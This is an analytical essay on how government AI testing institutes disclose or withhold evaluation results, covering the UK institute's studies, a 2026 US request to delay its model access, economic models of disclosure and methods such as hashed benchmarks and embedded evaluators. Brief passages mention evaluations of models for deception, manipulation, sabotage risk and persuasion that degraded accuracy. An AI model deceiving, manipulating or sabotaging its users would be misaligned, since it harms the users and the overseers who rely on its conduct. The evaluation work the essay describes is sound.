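The institute's first work on ordinary users concerned bias. In 2024 it described an experiment in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. When told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When told that the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. This was a typical consumer-facing evaluation, except that the institute did not name the model.

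*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, including researchers from the institute, reports a much larger study. In three experiments, almost 77,000 participants in Britain talked with chatbots that tried to change their political views. The team used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and compared participants' views with those of people who had not had such a conversation.

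How the researchers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or whether it tailored its arguments to the individual. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt made them up to 27% more so. These increases are relative, so a 51% gain would turn an average shift of 8 points into one of about 12. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

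The study is public and concerns ordinary people, but its design resembles a hazard test. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade, and trained some of them to do it better, to find out what someone trying to sway voters could achieve. They did not measure how far a chatbot sways a person who has only asked it to explain a tax policy. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas voters at home may lose interest after two messages.

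The Trends Report covered emotional reliance. The institute surveyed people in Britain about using AI for emotional support or company, and looked at what members of an online forum about AI companions wrote when the service went down. Some described feelings that resembled withdrawal. These posts are a reason to take reliance seriously, but people who post about an outage are probably among the most attached users, so the posts can't show how common the problem is.

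In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It covers five languages in text and speech, and its questions are based on how real users try to find out. Of the institute's recent work, it is the closest to a test a consumer association might run.

### Whether the 2025 change of remit pushed public-interest work aside

Critics of combined institutions can cite the institute's change of remit in February 2025 as evidence that security work displaces all other work. The institute had published results on bias as part of a research programme on AI's effects on society. The government then dropped bias and freedom of speech from the remit on the same day it put "Security" in the institute's name.

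The institute's later work doesn't fit that account very well. The persuasion study, the work on emotional reliance and RealityTest all appeared after the change. The institute kept studying ordinary users, and on a larger scale than before. There is also no public sign that secrecy was the difficulty, since testing a chatbot's career advice doesn't require a security clearance. Ministers may have wanted to avoid a political argument, because bias and free speech are contentious in a way that emotional reliance is not.

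The change shows that ministers control the agenda. The remaining user research is mostly about manipulation and deception, which security officials can also see as threats. The institute now has no obvious place for subjects without a link to security, such as whether a chatbot treats rich and poor teenagers alike or gives correct advice about refunds. A minister removed one such subject with a press release, and nothing in the institute's published policy would have prevented it.

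### The American request of September 2026

In September 2026 it became clear that the institute's access to new models also depended on a foreign government, which, unlike ministers, does not answer to the British Parliament.

Early that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. Kelly (2026) described this in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* as the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had made the model available only to certain American organisations. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision caused fears in Britain that Washington alone would review the most advanced models.

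The explanation came on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was reportedly among the officials who had told CAISI to pause its public reports. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official also defended the request in comments to *Politico*, so there is little doubt that the White House made it.

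The official said that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's unbroken run of earlier tests of Anthropic's models, unless the American reviews had previously finished early enough to leave the institute time for its own tests.

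The number of models the institute missed is less certain. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before *Politico*'s story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to those launches, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld the models.

The White House seems to have relented within weeks. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that it had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the request, because it comes from one newspaper. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times, says that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions. White's letter of 4 December refers to Anthropic's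 continuing work with the institute on the security of its models. That work is consistent with a reversal, but the letter doesn't mention access before release.

The stated reason was about who should go first, and nothing in these reports suggests that the White House was punishing the institute for something it had published. But a tester that relies on voluntary access can lose it without having offended anyone, and whoever withdraws it need not give a public reason. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1 but had no legal means of getting it.

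The institute also could not wait for the launch and buy a subscription, as the consumer association in the refund example did, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

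## What outsiders can infer when a tester stays silent

UK AISI had no pre-release results to publish for Mythos 5.1 because it couldn't test the model. Without the press reports, outsiders couldn't have told from the institute's silence whether it had no results, was barred by secrecy rules from publishing them, or was free to publish but had hidden an embarrassing result.

A tester that is allowed to keep some results secret therefore has an excuse for hiding others. Economists have modeled a similar problem, in which sellers know more than their customers, and shown how much sellers can hide with such an excuse.

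### Why silence can give a bad result away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have promised "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, they should expect exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and reveals the true number.

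Smith gives an example in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course slides. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Outsiders will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by revealing their average. Once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45, and those above that level have a reason to reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst possible student has nothing to gain by revealing.

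Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. If this held for AI testing, nobody would have to force an institute to publish consumer results. Parents who knew that the institute had finished a child-safety test of a chatbot and was free to publish would infer from its silence that the chatbot had done very badly.

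Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one. If an institute wants a product to look good and publishes a short summary of 40 tests, readers should assume the same about the results it left out.

These results assume that buyers can tell when the seller is withholding something. Milgrom suggested dropping that assumption by making it uncertain how much data the seller has, but did not explore the idea.

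### How much an innocent excuse can hide

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold news that would affect the share price but not future earnings. In the version Smith teaches, a manager sometimes has no news and can't prove it, so investors can't distinguish that manager from one with bad news. Similarly, if an institute can't prove it was forbidden to publish, outsiders can't distinguish it from one that chose to withhold bad results.

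Let x be an AI product's quality rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, with every value equally likely. A product at 0.24 is better than 24% of products. The tester knows x, can't lie about it, and wants readers to think well of the product. The tester is free to publish with probability p, regardless of x. Readers know p, but not whether the tester was free to publish in a particular case.

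The tester will publish only if x is at least as high as the quality readers would infer from silence. Call this cut-off t. Silence can then arise in two ways:

- The tester was not free to publish. This has probability 1 − p, and the average quality is 1/2.
- The tester was free, but x was below t. This has probability pt, and the average quality is t/2.

Weighting the two averages by their probabilities gives the expected quality of a product about which the tester is silent:

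((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / ((1 − p) + pt)

For a product exactly at the cut-off, publication and silence must leave readers with the same impression, or the tester would move the cut-off. The expression above must therefore equal t. Multiplying out gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The total probability of silence, (1 − p) + pt, simplifies to √(1 − p). The table shows what this means for 100 tests.

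| Chance of being free to publish (p) | Cut-off (t) | Silent tests | Silent because not free | Silent by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71 | 50 | 21 |

A tester that is forbidden to publish one result in 100 can also hide nine bad ones, so 90% of its silences conceal a bad result. When it is forbidden to publish half its results, most of its silences are due to the ban, but it can hide results for mediocre products as well as terrible ones.

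If readers reason like this, a tester that hides bad results to make products look good doesn't fool them on average, but it does harm the products whose results really are secret. At p = 0.9 those products have an average quality of 0.5, but readers assume 0.24. Smith's slides cite a 2011 result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no other publication policy would lead readers to assume a lower quality when the tester stays silent.

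A tester that is always free to publish may also stay silent if publishing harms it, for example by losing it a company's goodwill. Suppose the harm from each publication is as bad for the tester as a drop of c in the product's perceived quality. Smith's condition for the cut-off t then becomes t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, the tester hides the worst fifth of its results, and if c is 0.5 or more, it publishes nothing.

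### Why the publication rate is a poor guide

In its first year, UK AISI published results for four of 16 AI models. In the mathematical model, an honest institute that was free to publish a quarter of the time would have the same publication rate on average. So would an institute that was free to publish 44% of the time but hid every result below 0.43. Readers can't tell the two apart from the publication rate alone.

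The spread of the published results is more informative, because an honest institute will sometimes publish a poor one. But four results are too few to show much, since even an honest institute's four results would all be above 0.43 about one time in nine. With ten results, that would happen less than one time in 200. This arithmetic illustrates the difficulty and is not evidence that UK AISI hid anything.

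Outsiders can learn more about consumer products by running their own tests. The consumer association in the refund example could buy and test the chatbots that an institute had tested but not reported on. If those chatbots did much worse than the ones in the institute's reports, that would suggest the institute was hiding bad results. Nobody outside government can easily make the same check on a secret test of nuclear knowledge.

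### When the tester wants some products to look bad

A government might want its own country's products to look good and a rival's to look bad. For the rival's products, the calculation is reversed. At p = 0.9, the tester hides every result above 0.76, and readers should assume that a product it is silent about has a quality of 0.76. If readers were sure that CAISI favoured American companies, they should treat its silence about an American model as bad news and about a Chinese model as good news. They might suspect such a preference because the Kimi K3 assessment left the American models anonymous.

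Readers learn less when they don't know which side the tester is on. Suppose they think it is equally likely to favour or oppose a developer. They then can't infer anything about quality from silence, so they assume a quality of 0.5. A friendly tester can hide everything below 0.5, and a hostile one can hide everything above it. Either way, at p = 0.9 the tester hides 45 results in every 100 tests by choice, compared with 22 when readers know its side.

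### Where real institutes differ from the model

Readers of a real institute's reports don't know p, the probability that it is free to publish a result, and p varies by subject. An institute has few legal reasons to withhold a score on refund law, so p should be close to 1 and silence should strongly suggest a bad score. For hacking tests that use secret software flaws, p may be low and silence may reveal little about the score. If an institute does both kinds of testing and says only that it "tested" a chatbot, without saying which tests it ran, a parent can't tell whether to worry about its silence.

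A sudden change in a tester's publication rules also changes what outsiders can infer from its silence. After officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, its silence about any one model became much less informative, because CAISI would probably have said nothing whatever the result.

The model also assumes that the tester's freedom to publish does not depend on the result, but officials are more likely to classify an alarming result than a reassuring one. Suppose an institute publishes everything it is allowed to, and officials block half of the results for the most dangerous fifth of models and none of the others. Anyone, including an attacker, could then infer from the institute's silence that a model is in the most dangerous fifth. To keep that secret, the institute would also have to stay silent about some harmless models.

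The buyers in Grossman's example could count the apples, but Grossman warned that the argument works badly for claims that are hard to verify, such as a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers. A test score based on secret questions is harder to verify than a count of apples but easier than the doctor's claim. The tester could also avoid a bad result, and so have nothing to hide, by using weak elicitation or not running the test.

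Other differences give real institutes more reason to publish bad results than the tester in the model has. That tester cares only about how a product looks today, whereas an institute that hopes to publish for decades also needs readers to trust it. Smith notes that company managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of this kind can't explain how often managers do so. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear that investors will sue them for staying silent. An institute could have the first motive, but where no law requires it to publish, it has less reason to fear lawsuits.

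### Whether people are sceptical enough

The calculations also assume that readers think carefully about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. In theory, the receivers' suspicion of silence should have forced the senders to disclose.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. Unless they received repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, and senders seem to have withheld information because they expected this.

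Such credulity gives the tester more reason to hide results. Suppose half the readers reason correctly and the other half assume that a product with no published result is average. At p = 0.9, the cut-off below which the tester hides a result rises from 0.24 to 0.38, and the tester chooses to hide 34 results per 100 tests instead of 22. If every reader were credulous, it would hide 45. Credulous readers make their worst mistakes when silence is most likely to be deliberate, because the hidden products are then furthest below average.

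The experiment was a simple game, and people may think harder about a product they are giving to a child. But they get less feedback outside the laboratory. If an institute hides a chatbot's bad result, its readers may never learn that they were too trusting. Journalists, rival companies and consumer groups could make readers somewhat more sceptical by pointing out which results an institute has not published.

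### What AI companies choose to disclose

AI companies' own disclosures also fall well short of the full disclosure that unravelling predicts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their models and business. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

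The fall occurred partly because Wan and colleagues revised many of the index's 100 items and added companies, including xAI. But some companies had also become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but no longer did so in 2025.

Companies usually disclosed some results from tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but many gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before its release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can make a high score almost meaningless, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows.

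If customers were extremely sceptical, a company with little overlap between its training and test data would announce this to stand out, and its rivals would have to follow. None has done so. That doesn't prove that they all have something to hide, because overlap may be expensive to measure, disclosing details of training data can cause legal trouble, and customers may not ask.

The pattern of scores fits the last explanation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than consumer-focused ones, perhaps because professional buyers ask more questions. But the index measures what companies disclose, so it can't show whether what they withheld was unfavourable.

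### Promising in advance to publish

A tester can commit, before it sees any results, to publishing everything it legally can. In the model, it then stays silent only when it is legally barred from publishing, so readers should assume that a product with unpublished results is average. At p = 0.9, the number of unpublished tests falls from 32 in 100 to 10, and readers value the products in those tests at 0.5 instead of 0.24. The tester can no longer protect bad products by staying silent, but its legitimate secrets no longer make good products look bad.

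The commitment has to be binding because the tester will want to break it as soon as there is a bad result. NIST's face recognition programme comes close, because developers must agree to be named before they know their scores.

A vague promise adds little to what outsiders can infer from a tester's silence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

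Stelling and colleagues studied promises about managing catastrophic risks, but a promise to publish can fail for the same reasons. UK AISI's aim of publishing "a select portion" of its results is similarly vague. A useful publication rule would set a deadline, list the permitted reasons for secrecy, name the person who decides whether one applies, and require a public record of any change to the rule. Outsiders would also need to know which tests the institute had started, since otherwise it could abandon an awkward test and deny having started it. Technical proofs that a test took place could help prevent this.

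Even under a strict rule, if officials decide what is secret after seeing the scores, they can classify results they dislike, and an honest institute's silence will still suggest that a model is dangerous. They can avoid both problems by deciding, before running each test, whether its scores will be public. For example, an institute might decide to publish every child-safety score and withhold every score on a particular pathogen test. Outsiders could then infer nothing about a model's pathogen score from the institute's silence.

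## Ways to disclose part of a secret test

An institute that doesn't publicly release any scores from its pathogen test can still publish how it ran the test, let a trusted outsider read the results, or use cryptography to prove one fact without revealing the rest. Some of these methods let anyone with a computer check the tester's work, while others require the public to trust the few people who have seen it.

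### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

The simplest method is to agree on what a report must contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society before drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a list of 28 criteria for reports on tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was made and marked, elicitation, the model's scores, a human comparison, and the testers' interpretation. A report earns a point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Some criteria are alternatives, so a report on a multiple-choice test with a human comparison has to meet only 20.

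Under the standard, a report must state which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how uncertain the scores are. It must also explain whether a score could show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would show this and say whether the testers chose them before or after running the test. In the standard's sample text, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A tester who registers a threshold in advance can't move it after seeing a bad result.

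STREAM requires a report to include at least one question and answer, but lets the tester black out most of both. Its sample question asks for a way to enhance a pathogen. The names of the pathogen and the trait are removed, as are four steps of the answer, with a note that those steps ran to about 600 words. Readers can still see that the test demands a long laboratory procedure and not just a fact. The sample also lists the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile, so readers know it is of typical difficulty.

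A developer can also leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as an AI security institute. The report must then include a statement from that party about what it saw.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a bad test can earn full marks if the tester describes it honestly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. Even so, most testers would have to disclose far more than they do now to meet the standard. Reuel and colleagues compared public documentation for AI benchmarks with their own list of what it should contain, and the median benchmark covered only 10.7% of the list.

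A government institute could also follow STREAM. The British institute's 2024 results on 101 microbiology questions would have failed the criterion on model versions because the institute didn't name the models, which it could have done without revealing any questions. But STREAM relies on government institutes as trusted outsiders to vouch for what companies keep secret about their tests, so an institute reporting on its own secret tests would need someone else to vouch for it.

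### Sharing by tiers with partner institutes

Another country's institute could do this. Thurnherr suggests that the British and American institutes decide what to share with such partners by asking two questions about each kind of information. Might it include a company's proprietary information? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable models or threaten national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the wider network, though they might still give it to one trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

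The default tier includes evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as the British institute's Inspect. The middle tier includes detailed test methods and forecasts of future models' abilities. The most restricted tier includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), access to unreleased models, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. Thurnherr accepts that these categories are too broad and that the right decision often depends on how detailed the information is.

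The public sees none of this directly, and benefits only if the partner would publicly object to a misleading summary or put its own name to the results, as the American and British institutes both did for Kimi K3. A partner that depends on an ally for information has good reason to keep its criticism private.

Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a company that fears leaks may stop cooperating. Thurnherr adds that too much sharing may leave institutes with a research "monoculture", in which nobody tries a different approach. A second opinion is less useful if the partner has the same methods and blind spots. Governments can also cut off a partner, as the White House briefly did to the British institute in September 2026.

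Most consumer results, such as a chatbot's score on refund law, would fall in the default tier, and an institute could also publish them.

### Hashed benchmarks

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a dangerous test without its answers. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords.

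The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts write questions with short answers. They hash each answer together with its question and send the questions and hashes to an organiser.
2. The organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they are confident about and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The organiser drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
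4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the hashed answers.

A developer can then ask its model the questions, hash the model's answers and count the matches. The developer doesn't have to show its model to anyone, and even the organiser never sees the correct answers. Including the question in the hash, which cryptographers call salting, stops an attacker from hashing a list of likely answers once and reusing it for every question.

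Changing one character changes the whole hash, so "sodium chloride" and "NaCl" would count as different answers. Each question therefore needs a single exact answer, such as a chemical's standard name. A hashed benchmark can test whether a model knows which chemical to use, but it can't grade a long laboratory procedure.

The main weakness of publishing hashed answers is that an attacker can guess them. If a question has four options, the attacker can hash all four and see which one matches. Making the hash function slower hardly helps, because even at one minute per hash, an attacker could recover every answer to a 500-question test in about 33 hours. Hashing would therefore not hide the answers to a multiple-choice test like WMDP, the public hazard test.

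Answers to open questions are harder to guess, but an attacker may have a good list of candidates. Suppose the answer is one of a million known chemical names and each hash takes one second. The attacker can try the whole list in 11.6 days. Bricman suggests settings that allow only about one hash a minute on one core of an ordinary processor, so trying the whole list would take nearly two years. But an attacker who rents 1,000 such cores needs less than 17 hours. Slow hashing also delays honest users, who would need more than eight hours on one core to check 500 answers.

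Better AI models make guessing even easier. A model that rarely gets an answer right the first time may include it among its first 100 guesses, and an attacker can check those against the hash first. Bricman replies that such a model already had the knowledge to some extent, but the attacker couldn't tell which guess was right without the hash. For the same reason, American officials must not confirm suspected nuclear secrets, so a hashed benchmark would be a poor choice for nuclear weapons. Revealing only the total number of correct answers wouldn't solve the problem either, because an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total changed.

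The questions are public, which creates an attention hazard, meaning they could draw attention to dangerous ideas. Bricman cites a report on an al-Qaeda computer, according to which the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies kept warning how simple they were to make. One remedy is to hide the dangerous questions among harmless ones. But if a tenth are dangerous, a model could score 90% and still get every dangerous one wrong, or score 10% and get them all right.

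Finally, the developer grades its own model and can lie about the score. Once the model is on sale, anybody can repeat the test on the public version, but outsiders can't check a claim about an unreleased version or one without safeguards.

### Secure hardware and attested audits

Special hardware could make it much harder to lie about the score. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that can run a program without letting even the computer's owner see inside. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders check exactly which program ran.

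In an attested audit, the institute and the developer would first both inspect the testing program. The developer encrypts its model and the institute encrypts its questions, so that only an enclave running this program can read them. The program runs the test, then releases the score and a signed statement with the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. This keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the institute.

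Outsiders would know that a fixed test ran on a fixed model and gave that score. If the institute later revealed the questions, anyone could hash them to check that it hadn't changed them. With an open-weight model, anyone could also check that the downloadable file was the one the institute tested. Customers of a closed model never receive the file, so the company would have to run its commercial service on similar hardware to prove that it was selling the same model.

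Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same job using mathematics instead of a trusted chip. They let someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing what went into it. Bricman suggests them as a future remedy for false scores. Charnock and colleagues think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs will probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before testers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

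The hardware can also fail. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel's enclaves, and anyone with such a key can forge an attestation.

Even perfect hardware can't show that the test was good. A program that gives the model one attempt at each question and no tools will produce a misleadingly low score with a genuine attestation. So will a test with a faulty answer key. OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers read the tasks, but outsiders can't read the tasks in an attested audit. Attestation also suits automatic tests much better than red-teaming, where experts improvise.

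An attestation also doesn't prevent selective disclosure. An institute could run ten audits and publish only the one it liked. To prevent this, it could post hashes of the model and the test in a public log before each audit, so that outsiders would notice if no result followed. The log would reveal that a test was under way, but not the model's name or the subject of the test. The institute could still leave a test out of the log, so someone with inside access would have to check that the log was complete.

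### Outside reviewers with inside access

Someone who can read the whole test can judge whether it was good. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for outside evaluators.

In private, the two companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. One source said the secrets a company values most can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. When they overlap,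 redacting the secrets also removes evidence about the risk.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

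OpenAI set out its own principles in September. They include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one assessor's terms in detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI has to approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant each request for more access. It will see the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI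 uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models.

Transluce controls the rest of the report. OpenAI covers computing and other practical costs but pays Transluce nothing else. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

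Apollo Research, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, is also allowed to explain the limits of its work in public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo has already done so. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps so far that Apollo won't be able to tell whether the models can act against users. If Apollo later finds nothing alarming, readers will know that limited access may be the reason.

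OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

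METR's earlier work shows what such reviewers can add. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It had read the unredacted report and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote private reports, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR states in the public report that, except where noted, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reviewer with a security clearance could add a similar statement to a government institute's report without revealing secrets.

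A reviewer can also catch a summary that is accurate but unhelpful. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered it more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

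They still can't check all of METR's reasoning, because METR's report is the redacted one that Anthropic refused to give Parliament in full. Like government institutes, the reviewers depend on the companies, which choose them and can decline to renew their access.

### Redaction rules in California and the European Union

A company can change the terms of a voluntary review when it negotiates the next one. Legal rules are harder to change, and two recent sets address redaction directly.

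California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

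Under this rule, readers of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report might have learned which reason applied to each gap. But the statute doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted document to an official when it publishes the redacted one. Unless the state later investigates, the developer is the only judge of whether a redaction was necessary. The developer must keep the unredacted text, which may discourage flagrant abuse because an investigator could ask for it.

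The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on disclosure to a regulator. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of these models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office doesn't have to rely on examples chosen by the company. Companies publish only a summary for the public, where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

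The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only put questions to the model and receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they can also see some of its inner workings and receive substantial information. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model and receive comprehensive information. The proposal doesn't bind the AI Office, so a company could argue that the lowest level is enough.

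Both sets of rules apply to AI developers, not government testers. An institute could still adopt their best features by stating the reason for each redaction and giving the full report to an official outside its own chain of command.

### Which parts outsiders can check

The table applies each method to the six parts of a test. "Anyone" means the public can check the part, and "reviewer" means only a trusted reader can. "Stated" means the public must rely on a statement from the tester or developer.

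| Method | That the test took place | Test items | Elicitation | Scores | Pass threshold | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM report | Stated | One redacted example | Stated; reviewer for sensitive details | Stated | Stated | No |
| Tiered sharing | Reviewer, case by case | Reviewer, case by case | Reviewer, case by case | Reviewer, case by case | No | No |
| Hashed benchmark | No | Anyone, for questions only | No | Anyone, once the model is on sale | No | No |
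| Attested audit | Anyone | Anyone, but only that they didn't change | Anyone, but only that it didn't change | Anyone | Only if the program includes it | No |
| Reviewers with inside access | Reviewer | Reviewer, if the terms allow | Reviewer, if the terms allow | Reviewer | Reviewer, if the terms allow | Reviewer, if the terms allow |
| SB 53 | Stated | No | No | Stated in summary | Stated | Stated |
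| EU code of practice | Reviewer | Reviewer, from samples | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |

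## Ways to organise secret and public testing, and their record

None of these methods helps if the people who control a tester can stop it from using them. Judging how a government organises the work therefore means asking who can block publication, who controls the tester's money and access to models, and who can check what the tester withholds.

Governments have tried at least four arrangements for work that is partly secret and partly public. They have given both kinds of work to one agency, set up a public arm inside a secret agency, had one tester write public and classified versions of its findings, or divided the work between separate bodies. The older examples come from codebreaking and weapons testing, but they involved similar conflicts.

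### One agency with both missions

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects the US government's own. The best argument for combining the two is that people who break codes know which ones are likely to resist attack. The agency has sometimes put that knowledge to public use, as when it designed SHA-2, a family of hash functions that websites around the world rely on.
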